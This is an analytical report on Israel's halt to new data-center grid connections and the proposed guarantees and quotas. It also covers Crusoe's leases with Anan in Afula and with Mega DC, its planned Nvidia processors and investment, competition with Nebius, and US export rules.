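By late September, the Authority was considering a much stronger deterrent, a guarantee of about NIS 2 million per megawatt. Globes reported that developers would pay it when they applied and get it back when they received a building permit. In October, NEWSru.co.il instead described it as security for finishing construction on time, which would tie up the money for longer.

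For a 100-megawatt project, the guarantee would be NIS 200 million, a hundred times the yearly fee in the June draft. A serious developer would eventually get the money back, but at 7% interest, for example, tying it up would cost NIS 14 million a year. Someone who had requested 500 megawatts for a shopping center on the off chance of approval would need NIS 1 billion.

In October, the Authority's board added the limits of 200 megawatts per site and 1,300 megawatts for all new connections. The per-site limit would rule out 50 of the projects Noga has on record, including Mega DC's plan for Hadera. Board members argued that this limit would allow more data centers to be built and protect the grid from the sudden loss of a very large one, according to NEWSru.co.il.

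| | June draft | Autumn proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About NIS 1 million a year for each 50 MW | Refundable guarantee of NIS 2 million per MVA |
| For a 100 MW project | About NIS 2 million a year | About NIS 200 million |
| Limit per site | None reported | 200 MVA |
| Limit on new connections | None reported | 1,300 MVA, including 300 for domestic use |
| Power cuts when demand is very high | Allowed at short notice | Allowed |

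The 1,300 megawatts are almost certainly an addition to the 1,500 already committed, although Globes described them as the total for the industry. If they were the total, the new limit would be lower than the amount Noga has promised. Israelinfo also calls them an additional quota and reports that the two amounts together could bring data centers to as much as 20% of national consumption in seven years. This fits the Authority's estimate that 1,500 megawatts are 10% of consumption, which would make 2,800 megawatts about 19%.

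Most applicants would still receive no capacity, according to *רק 4% מהבקשות יאושרו* ("Only 4% of requests will be approved") (Eretz, 2026). The 4% seems to count only the 1,000 megawatts open to data centers with foreign customers, which are 3.7% of the 27,000 requested. With the 300 megawatts reserved for domestic computing, the share is nearly 5%.

Another 1,300 megawatts within seven years is hard to reconcile with Zrahia's statement that the system is full until 2035. The power cuts may partly explain this, because Noga can connect more customers if it can disconnect some of them during the worst hours. The Authority may also expect some of the earlier commitments to fall through.

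As of December 5, the Authority had not made a final decision on the rules. The public consultation had closed on December 1, with ministries, energy companies, investors and campaign groups sharply divided. The halt was due to expire on December 7, and Israelinfo reported a proposal to extend it if the Authority had not approved the rules by then. Even if the Authority approved them immediately, developers would have to wait for new permits. In October, NEWSru.co.il wrote that the first ones were at least several months away.

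### Does Afula have its connection?

The best evidence that Anan had some approval before July 20 is that Crusoe had already signed two leases there, one in April and another by late June. A tenant planning to spend more than a billion dollars on processors would normally insist on a connection permit. Anan's construction crews were also already at work. But neither the leases nor the construction proves that Anan had a permit, since Globes noted that Israeli developers sometimes buy land without securing a power supply.

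Europe Israel and Data Center Map both list 64 MVA for Afula, but neither says whether Noga approved that capacity or Anan only planned for it. Anan does have a supply agreement at Tsor'a. Globes also listed Haifa among the sites where Mega Or holds a permit, so at least one of Crusoe's other Israeli locations has a reported connection.

If the approved amount is 64 MVA, it equals about 61 megawatts at Israelinfo's ratio of 0.95 megawatts per MVA. The table compares that with the power the site might need at its design PUE of 1.3.

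| Capacity at Afula | Supply needed if the figure is total draw | Supply needed if the figure is IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's first 40 MW | 40 MW | 52 MW |
| Crusoe's two leases, 80 MW | 80 MW | 104 MW |
| The whole site, 100 MW | 100 MW | 130 MW |

So 64 MVA would be enough for Crusoe's first lease on either reading, but not for both leases. Anan would need another 19 to 43 megawatts before Crusoe could use all the capacity it has leased.

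Anan also had at least one request with Noga. Globes named the company among the applicants on a partial list that leaked from Noga's website in August, but gave no site or number of megawatts. CTech and Ynetnews don't mention Afula among their examples of Noga's projects. Anan may have asked for more power at Afula, but it could equally have applied for Tsor'a or one of the new sites it was thought to be buying.

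These reports therefore don't show whether Noga approved a connection at Afula before the halt, for how many megawatts, or what Anan requested there. The 100 megawatts reported in The Jerusalem Post is only planned capacity, which can differ greatly from the approved connection, as it did at Hadera.

An approval would give Anan good but incomplete protection. The Authority promised that the halt wouldn't affect existing commitments. But in its July circular it also announced a special hearing on commitments that don't meet the new threshold conditions, and on developers that fail a test of financial strength. Globes reported that the Authority had not yet set either standard.

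Anan should do fairly well in such a hearing. It has a tenant, a building under construction and an investment agreement with Bank Leumi's investment arm, while many of its competitors have only a plot of land. Its main weakness is that it has no operating experience. The conditions described in July concerned seriousness and money, which favors Anan, but the final conditions could be broader.

If Anan needs more power, it will have to compete for the new quota. The limit of 200 MVA per site wouldn't restrict it, because even the largest figure in the table is equivalent to only 137 MVA. To add the 43 megawatts that Crusoe's two leases might require, Anan would need about 45 MVA and a guarantee of about NIS 90 million. The extra capacity would probably have to come from the 1,000 MVA open to exporters of computing, since Crusoe's local head wants to sell Israeli computing abroad.

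Afula's location could help. The Authority proposed treating the center of the country, where consumption exceeds generation, differently from outlying regions, where generation exceeds consumption. Afula is in the north and would probably count as outlying, but the rules for dividing the quota were still undecided when the consultation began. The Authority also proposed benefits for developers that build their own solar panels and batteries. The nearby Ta'anach solar fields belong to another company, so they probably wouldn't earn Anan those benefits.

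Timing could be a bigger problem than the quota. Israelinfo says a new substation takes three to five years, so if the second building needs one and Anan starts on it only after the halt, the building would open in 2030 or later. Globes forecasts that Crusoe will have about 150 megawatts in Israel by mid-2028, which is plausible only if Anan has already secured most of the power for both leases or can get it through existing equipment.

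### Power plants and transmission lines

Even with approval, the electricity supply also depends on new power plants being built. The government plans 13 new gas-fired plants by 2040, and six have their financing, according to Globes' *Nvidia exposes strains on Israel's electricity grid* (2026). The first, Kesem, will start supplying electricity only in 2029, and three of the six did not yet have signed gas agreements. Globes' *Cabinet approves 3 power plants, 2 solar farms* (2026) reports that in November the cabinet moved three more power plants and two solar farms to a faster planning process. This can't help much before the 2030s, because a plant takes an average of 9 to 12 years to go from planning to operation, according to CTech.

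Work on the transmission network is also behind schedule. The State Comptroller of Israel (2024) found that both generation and the network needed rapid development. Noga prepared its plan for the period up to 2030 in August 2022, but the energy minister did not approve the transmission part until November 2023. The Israel Electric Corporation then invested NIS 5.3 billion in the grid in 2024 and NIS 5.5 billion in 2025, against a planned average of NIS 5.8 billion. That is only 5 to 9% below plan, yet the Authority admits that 80% of the network projects are behind schedule, so money is evidently only part of the problem. Residents object to new lines near their homes, and planning committees spent years disputing which lines could go underground.

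Data centers are only one source of pressure on the grid. Noga expects electricity consumption to grow 5.2% a year in the near future, partly because of electric cars and population growth. Average consumption is 9,000 megawatts, so the first year's growth alone would be about 470 megawatts, equivalent to more than four sites the size of Afula.

Forecasts disagree on how heavily data centers will use their connections. An association of private electricity producers expects 2,100 megawatts of data centers in 2030 to consume 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to NEWSru.co.il. Running at full power all year, they would use 18.4 billion, so the forecast assumes that they will average 38%:

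7 billion ÷ (2,100,000 kW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.38

The Authority's estimate that 1,500 megawatts of data centers will make up 10% of national consumption implies that they will use at least 60% of that capacity on average, and more as total consumption rises. The producers may be allowing for data centers that have opened but are still installing computers. That would be reasonable for Afula, where Crusoe is likely to install its processors in stages. But Noga has to plan for all customers using their full reserved capacity at once, which in Israel is likely to happen on a hot day, when air conditioners and the data centers' chillers use the most power.

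Emmanuel Levy heads Phinergy, an Israeli developer of backup power systems. In *More data centers, same grid*, he argued that the Authority should distinguish between the energy a data center uses over a year and the power the grid must guarantee at every moment. A developer could connect years earlier if it agreed to draw less in defined periods. It could postpone some computing, use batteries for short interruptions, and run its own generators for longer ones.

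Afula illustrates his point. Suppose the site needs 104 megawatts and has a guaranteed supply of 61. If the grid can't provide the other 43 for a hundred hours a year, the site would be short 4,300 megawatt-hours, about half a percent of its yearly use. Refusing the connection because of those hours would waste a great deal of capacity, and the site's planned generators could presumably cover the shortfall.

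Levy's company could profit from such a rule, but the argument is sound for AI training, which can pause and resume. It is weaker for running a finished model, because users expect immediate answers. Data center companies have also criticized the version in the June draft, which would let Noga disconnect them at short notice. Crusoe may have promised its own customers continuous service, so it would matter a lot how often Noga could disconnect the site and with how much warning.

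### What the government and the industry want

The Authority called the halt "a proportionate step" that balanced the industry's needs against the state's duty to supply everyone reliably. Zrahia defended Noga's earlier approvals, saying it had followed the existing rules. He said Israel will have to approve more generating capacity if it wants many more data centers.

Some developers called the halt "a failure that indicates a lack of understanding of the market" and said it delayed the government's own AI policy. They worried about losing customers, and banks were nervous about projects they had promised to finance. Other developers welcomed the halt. One told Globes that competitors had obtained approvals "on the basis of mere promises" and that clear criteria were overdue.

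This disagreement largely reflects commercial interests. Developers with permits gain when new developers can't enter the market, because tenants have fewer sites to choose from. Globes counted the US companies EdgeConneX and Serverfarm among the beneficiaries, since they seldom buy land without a power connection. The halt makes Anan's Afula site more valuable if the company has the permits it needs there, but it makes Anan's unbuilt sites elsewhere less valuable.

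Yonit Goldberg, who chairs the Israel Data Centers Association, accepted that the Authority has to keep the system stable and wanted it to stop speculative requests from blocking capacity. But she asked for a quick, transparent way to choose viable projects instead of a general halt, and for more investment in generation and distribution. The autumn proposal includes part of what she asked for, but it came after the long wait she had warned against.

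Avi Simhon, who chairs the National Economic Council, is the main supporter of faster construction within the government. He is promoting a bill that would define data centers as national infrastructure and make them easier to plan. Eretz reported that developers could also expect exemptions from public tenders for land. Globes doubted that the grid could handle the additional data centers. Easier planning would shorten what is already the shortest part of the process, and a developer with a building permit would still wait just as long for power.

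The Israel AI National Directorate, a new body in the Prime Minister's Office, takes a more restrained view, concluding that Israel needs no more than 2 gigawatts for data centers. Industry estimates put the likely allocation at up to 2.5 gigawatts. If developers built everything in the autumn proposal and the existing commitments, the total would be about 2.8 gigawatts, more than either figure. The directorate would also help examine applicants under the conditions that Globes described in September.

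In June, the Finance Ministry wanted a special tax on data centers, according to NEWSru.co.il. Policy papers in July discussed moving data centers to outlying regions and requiring them to generate some of their own power, Globes reported. The Israel Electric Corporation builds grid connections but can't approve them on its own. Noam Shriki, who manages smart grid technology there, promised at a Globes conference in November that the company would not be a barrier to data center growth.

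### Pollution, gas and electricity bills

Israel's environment ministry estimates that pollution from generating the extra electricity for data centers would cause about NIS 2 billion of damage a year, and that their backup generators would add more than NIS 1 billion, according to Israelinfo. The figure for generators is surprisingly high, because a data center normally runs them only for tests and power failures. The ministry may be assuming that operators will use them more often, for example when Noga cuts supply at times of high demand. If so, the flexible connections that Levy recommends would save grid capacity but worsen local air quality, unless operators used something cleaner than diesel.

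Israel limits natural gas exports to keep a reserve for its own population. Lobby 99, an Israeli public interest group, objects to power plants burning that gas to run computers for foreign customers. It argues that this exports the gas indirectly and keeps the pollution in Israel. Crusoe's plans for Afula fit this description well.

The objection is strongest if gas is scarce. The Dayan Committee, which reviewed gas policy for the government, found that Israel has enough for about 20 years unless companies discover more. It assumed that electricity consumption would grow by no more than 3.2% a year and didn't examine a data center boom in detail, so the gas could run out sooner. But the state could tax computing exports as it does gas exports, and a data center can buy solar power for part of its needs. Whether computing exports are a good use of the gas depends on how much of the income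 stays in Israel, and most of Crusoe's spending at Afula would go to Nvidia.

Households may also have to help pay for new power plants and lines. Israel has no separate electricity rate for large data centers, and Globes warned that all consumers would share the cost. The Authority doesn't currently expect its plan to raise household rates. Both could be right at different times, because data centers will eventually help pay for the network, but the Israel Electric Corporation has to start expanding it years before they use much power.

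The national reports on the Crusoe lease and the halt include no environmental objections from Afula residents. That is weak evidence of local support, because objections to a building usually go to a planning committee and may never reach the national press. Nearby residents would have most reason to ask about noise from the cooling equipment and exhaust from the generators.

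## What has Crusoe added in Israel since, and who will use it?

In June 2026, Crusoe leased another 40 megawatts from Anan in Afula and signed for 67.6 megawatts with Mega DC. This brought its total in Israel to 147.6 megawatts, almost four times its total in April. The Electricity Authority halted new connection requests in July. Neither Crusoe nor the Israeli press has named a customer for any of Crusoe's capacity in Israel.

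### The June leases

Crusoe and Mega DC signed their agreement in the second half of June, according to Globes. Most of the capacity is at Idan HaNegev, an industrial park between Lahavim and Rahat in southern Israel. The rest is in Haifa, where Mega DC is building with the property company Gav-Yam.

| Site | Landlord | Capacity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afula, first lease | Anan | 40 MW | Not disclosed |
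| Afula, second lease | Anan | 40 MW | Not disclosed |
| Haifa | Mega DC | 10 MW | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Idan HaNegev, first half | Mega DC | 28.8 MW | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Idan HaNegev, second half | Mega DC | 28.8 MW | First quarter of 2028 |

Mega DC expects revenue of $85 million a year from the two sites, but it can't earn that much before 2028. If the revenue is proportional to capacity, Haifa alone will bring in about $13 million a year until Idan HaNegev opens.

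The Mega DC figures are easier to interpret than Anan's. ServerNews' *Crusoe инвестирует в израильские ЦОД $10 млрд* (2026) ("Crusoe invests $10 billion in Israeli data centers") gives the construction cost at Idan HaNegev as $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity, so the 57.6 megawatts there are IT load. The 10 megawatts in Haifa probably are too. With a PUE of 1.3 to 1.4, the two sites would need 88 to 95 megawatts from the grid.

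Crusoe's total of "about 150 megawatts" may therefore mix IT load with total draw. If Anan's 80 megawatts are total draw and Afula has a PUE of 1.4, only about 57 megawatts will reach the computers, and Crusoe will have about 125 megawatts of IT load in Israel.

### What the $10 billion would buy

Globes put Crusoe's total investment in Israel at $10 billion over 10 to 15 years, including Afula. Most of that would go to Nvidia. Crusoe promised at least 45,000 processors from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which pairs the Rubin GPU with the Vera CPU.

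The figure of 45,000 processors may be the April estimate scaled up. Globes expected 12,000 processors in the first 40 megawatts, and the same density across 147.6 megawatts gives about 44,300. A similar calculation can check the cost. It uses April's estimates of Afula's rent, electricity costs and the price of a processor (about $146,000), and takes Mega DC's expected revenue as the rent at its two sites.

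| Cost | Over 10 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 processors, bought once | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Rent, $205 million a year | $2.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Electricity, $258 million a year | $2.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Total | $11.2 billion | $13.5 billion |

Both totals are above the published $10 billion. That figure may leave out electricity, since processors and fifteen years of rent come to about $9.6 billion, or Crusoe may be paying less per processor. At $125,000 each, the low end of the range implied by Globes' November estimates, the ten-year total would be $10.3 billion. $10 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate for one set of processors. Crusoe would probably need a second set within fifteen years, which would add several billion dollars.

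It is unclear how firm the promise is. Yariv told Globes, "We intend to bring Nvidia's newest processors", which is weaker than a commitment to buy 45,000 of them. The rent is a firmer obligation, at roughly $205 million a year once all the sites are open. Crusoe could save a lot of money by buying processors only as customers sign up, if its leases allow that.

Nvidia's sales practices limit that flexibility. It typically sells its chips two years ahead, and buyers need a close relationship with it to get priority, according to Globes. Crusoe has an advantage because Nvidia is one of its investors. But to fill Idan HaNegev in early 2028, Crusoe may have had to reserve processors in 2026, perhaps before it knew who would use them. The processors would cost $6.6 billion, more than the $3.9 billion Crusoe raised in September, so it would probably have to borrow or ask customers to pay in advance.

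### Developments from July to December

The Israeli reports from July to early December mention no further Crusoe lease. On November 30, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Crusoe, Nebius, Highrise AI and SDS would deploy more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel, in phases through 2030. Crusoe's share is "tens of thousands" of Rubin GPUs, which is consistent with the June promise but doesn't confirm the number given then.

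Globes estimated that the plan would increase the number of GPUs available for AI in Israel twentyfold. That implies there are about 10,000 today, close to the combined 8,000 at the two large sites the paper has described, Nebius's in Modi'in and SDS's in Beit Yehoshua. On that estimate, Crusoe's 45,000 GPUs would be more than four times as many as Israel has now.

Globes's estimate that all four companies' deals will need 450 to 500 megawatts is less convincing, because Crusoe and Nebius alone have leased about 350 or more. That would leave at most 150 megawatts for the 100,000 processors SDS is expected to receive, or 1.5 kilowatts each, less than half the power per processor in Crusoe's plans. Either the companies will need considerably more than 500 megawatts, or some of the capacity they have leased isn't for processors in this announcement.

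### Crusoe and Nebius

Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, is Crusoe's closest rival in Israel. In June, Globes estimated Nebius's capacity in the country at 120 megawatts and wrote that Crusoe would overtake it.

Nebius has since moved back ahead, with more than 200 megawatts under contract in Israel by November 30, according to The Jerusalem Post. Globes reported that month that Nebius had used an option to lease another 67 megawatts from Mega DC. But *Nebius获134MW数据中心新协议 AI算力增长获保障* (2026) ("Nebius gets new 134 MW data center agreement, securing AI computing growth"), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, describes a third agreement for 134 megawatts of IT load at two sites, due by the second quarter of 2028.

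The larger figure, 134 megawatts, fits better. CFi.CN puts Nebius's two earlier agreements at 88 megawatts, which matches the 8 at Modi'in plus the 80 that Nebius leased in January. Adding 134 gives 222 megawatts, consistent with "more than 200", while adding 67 gives only 155. Globes may have been describing one of the two sites, since 67 is exactly half of 134.

The new Nebius contract runs for seven years, with an option to extend it by five. Crusoe's investment plans suggest that its leases run for 10 to 15 years, in which case Nebius will be able to leave much sooner than Crusoe if demand falls. CFi.CN also reports that advance payments from customers will cover all the capital spending on new contracts, which would greatly reduce the risk to Nebius. It isn't clear whether this applies to the Israeli sites, and no report describes a similar arrangement for Crusoe in Israel.

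Nebius's one known customer in Israel is the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. When Nebius's Modi'in data center opened in October 2025, the agency was to use about 1,000 of the center's 4,000 processors for the national supercomputer, according to Globes' *AI data center planned for Beit Shemesh as Modi'in center opens*. Nebius was to lease the other 3,000 to private customers, whom the article didn't name. Microsoft and Meta are also Nebius clients, but Globes didn't connect either of them to its Israeli sites.

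| Company | Plans in Israel | Known customers in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | About 148 MW, at least 45,000 processors | None named |
| Nebius | More than 200 MW, tens of thousands of processors | Israel Innovation Authority |
| SDS | 100,000 processors by 2029 | Microsoft and Google, at an existing data center |
| Highrise AI | Size not disclosed | None named |

Nebius's experience in Modi'in is mildly encouraging for Crusoe. In October 2025 Nebius planned to double the number of processors there "subject to demand", and three months later it leased ten times the power the Modi'in site was using. That shows Nebius was confident, though most of its customers may be outside Israel.

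### Israeli users or foreign ones?

Crusoe has described its future users as both international and Israeli. In June, Yariv told Globes he believed international companies would choose to run their cloud and AI work in Israel, and that Crusoe wanted to make the country one of its largest markets. In November, he told The Jerusalem Post that the expansion would help "Israeli start-ups, enterprises and researchers". The same article said the capacity was meant for AI labs and model developers, without giving their nationality.

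Crusoe could serve both groups, and Yariv has long wanted Israeli companies to stop buying their computing abroad. Politics may also explain the change of emphasis. Between the two statements, the Electricity Authority halted new connections and proposed a separate quota for domestic computing, which made it more useful to mention local benefits. Yariv was also speaking at the time of an Nvidia event in Tel Aviv about Israel's AI industry.

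Israeli users alone are unlikely to fill 45,000 processors soon. The national supercomputer, the largest Israeli user with a published processor count, started with about 1,000. Local demand should grow as companies build more AI products, but Crusoe will compete for it with Nebius, SDS, Highrise and the cloud services Israeli companies already use. One large foreign AI company could rent as much capacity as hundreds of start-ups.

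Distance is not a major obstacle for foreign customers. Frankfurt is about 3,000 kilometers from Afula, and a signal in optical fiber takes roughly 30 milliseconds to make the round trip, or somewhat longer on real cable routes. A chatbot user wouldn't notice that delay, and it hardly matters for training. The customer has to move its training data to Israel, but can copy most of it once at the start.

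Crusoe has customers large enough to use all of its Israeli capacity. ServerNews wrote in June that the company had contracts for almost 5 gigawatts of AI data centers and would supply Meta with 1.6 gigawatts. Crusoe's Israeli leases equal about 3% of the contracted total, but they exceed its leases in Norway and Iceland combined. None of the reports links Meta, OpenAI, Oracle or Microsoft to the Israeli sites.

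### Should Israel export computing?

Yariv, who argues that Israel should export computing, told Globes in April that the country should treat its AI data centers as new "oil wells". A country with electricity and engineers can turn power into computing, which is easier to sell abroad than the power itself, especially for Israel, whose grid isn't connected to its neighbors'. The state would collect taxes from AI companies operating there.

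He wants the state to subsidize the electricity or let exporters pay for it in dollars. Crusoe's estimated electricity bill for its first Afula lease is about NIS 210 million a year, which is $58 million when a dollar buys NIS 3.6 and $70 million when it buys NIS 3. If Crusoe had fixed the price at $58 million, it would avoid that increase, but its electricity supplier would receive only NIS 175 million when a dollar buys NIS 3.

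Dollar pricing therefore moves the currency risk from Crusoe to the supplier, which would gain if the shekel weakened. That is reasonable to negotiate, especially since Israeli power plants generally buy natural gas at dollar prices, so a strong shekel lowers part of their costs too. But the supplier also pays wages and maintains equipment in shekels. If the state required it to accept dollars at a fixed price, someone else would have to cover its losses.

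A subsidy of one cent per kilowatt-hour on 147.6 megawatts, running all year, would cost the public about $13 million a year from the start. For the state to recover that through Israel's 23% corporate tax, Crusoe would have to earn about $56 million a year in additional taxable profit there. Crusoe might eventually earn that much, but spreading the cost of $6.6 billion of processors over six years would add $1.1 billion a year in expenses, which could wipe out its taxable profit in the early years.

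Crusoe's expansion weakens the case for a subsidy. It leased at three Israeli sites without one, and the four companies in Nvidia's November announcement signed their agreements without government involvement, according to Globes. If more companies are already coming than the grid can connect, cheaper electricity would mostly increase their profits. A subsidy would make more sense if foreign customers began to choose other countries because Israeli computing cost too much. That could happen, since the Gulf states are building on a larger scale and compete on several costs besides electricity.

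The objection to exports is that Israel doesn't have power to spare. Lobby 99 has made this argument about natural gas, and it applies to grid connections too. Crusoe's 147.6 megawatts are about a tenth of the 1,500 that Noga has committed to data centers. If foreign companies use most of those 1,500 megawatts, an Israeli hospital or university that wants its own data center may have to wait years for a connection.

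Some of what Crusoe pays Nvidia may come back to Israel, because Nvidia develops its networking processors there, at the former Mellanox. Local users could also rent from Crusoe instead of building for themselves, and a site may only be worth opening because of large foreign customers. To guarantee local access, the state could require neoclouds to reserve a share of their processors for Israeli users, as the government did at Modi'in by taking a quarter of them. According to Globes, the conditions the Authority was considering in September included a special license from the AI directorate. That license could be used to impose such a requirement on new sites.

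Whether exports are a good use of the power depends mostly on what else could use it. While the grid has spare capacity, Crusoe's payments help cover the cost of the network. Once that capacity is used up, each megawatt that serves a foreign AI company is unavailable to an Israeli factory or data center, and the case for charging exporters more becomes stronger than the case for subsidizing them.

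### Is there enough demand?

When Crusoe signed its first lease, Globes warned that many Israeli data centers were being built before they had a customer, and that some might stay empty. Only a few developers had announced tenants. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were growing more slowly in Israel than in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

The warning no longer applies to Anan's first 80 megawatts at Afula, but it still applies to much of the industry. Even if the four companies in Nvidia's announcement use 500 megawatts, that is only a third of what Noga has committed. Some of the rest will go to the large cloud companies and ordinary business computing. The remaining developers will need tenants they haven't announced, and the requests for 27,000 megawatts far exceeded any demand customers have shown.

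Investors see the same danger but are still investing. Ronny Zakay of the Israeli insurer Migdal, which had just invested $350 million in EdgeConneX, told Globes in July that "not everyone will be a 'winner'" and that there was always a fear of excess supply or new regulation. Nir Turner of Meitav, another investor, said demand exceeded supply and that the largest technology companies were asking data center developers for everything they could deliver on time. Both were talking about EdgeConneX, which has more than 90 data centers and long contracts with strong customers, so their confidence doesn't necessarily apply to a neocloud in Israel with no announced users.

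Nvidia's search for space is better evidence of a local shortage. In August, Globes reported that Nvidia would rent up to 4 megawatts at an existing data center in Kfar Saba, and linked the site's expansion plans to the lack of available data centers and the halt on connections. A company of Nvidia's size would be unlikely to rent so little if larger spaces were ready. But the shortage is of finished buildings with power in 2026, and Crusoe's Mega DC sites open in 2027 and 2028, when Nebius and SDS will also be adding a great deal of capacity.

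Demand can change, as it did at Crusoe's paused campus in Wyoming. Crusoe could not find a tenant for the site, and Google was among the customers it failed to win. Google has since acquired the site, according to Crusoe, which had by then chosen the location, obtained approvals and planned the power supply.

In Israel, Crusoe couldn't recover its money that way, because Anan and Mega DC own the buildings and grid connections, which are the scarce part. Crusoe could try to sublet its space, if the leases allow that, or move its processors to another country. If it installed all 45,000 processors and rented out none for a year, it would lose about $1.3 billion in rent and depreciation, even if it paid nothing for electricity.

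A supplier can share this risk. ServerNews has reported that AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI processors, would sell chips to Crusoe and rent them back if something went wrong. No report describes a similar promise from Nvidia for the Israeli sites. Crusoe may still have a customer it hasn't named, since AI companies often keep such contracts secret.

### US export rules

US export controls apply to Nvidia's processors wherever the buyer is based, so even a US company such as Crusoe may need a license to ship them to its own data center abroad. The US Commerce Department's October 2023 rules require licenses to ship advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. They exempt shipments to Israel unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

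In January 2025, the department issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for most of the world and limited how much computing power many countries, including Israel, could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. That left Israel under the earlier, more favorable treatment. The United Arab Emirates does need licenses, and in October 2025 Globes reported that Washington had approved the import of 500,000 Nvidia processors there.

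It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had added any new requirement for Israel by December 2026. Globes' reports on Crusoe's leases in April and June don't mention export licenses. Crusoe will need to follow the rules in force when each shipment leaves, probably in late 2027 or early 2028 for Idan HaNegev. Washington has changed its policy on AI chips repeatedly.

The rules may also affect whom Crusoe can serve. When the department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned companies about letting Chinese AI developers use US chips to train or run their models, including in data centers in other countries. In 2022, Anan's owners were negotiating with cloud providers, including Chinese ones. With Crusoe as the tenant and Nvidia processors in the building, Chinese AI companies would be much riskier customers than American or European ones.
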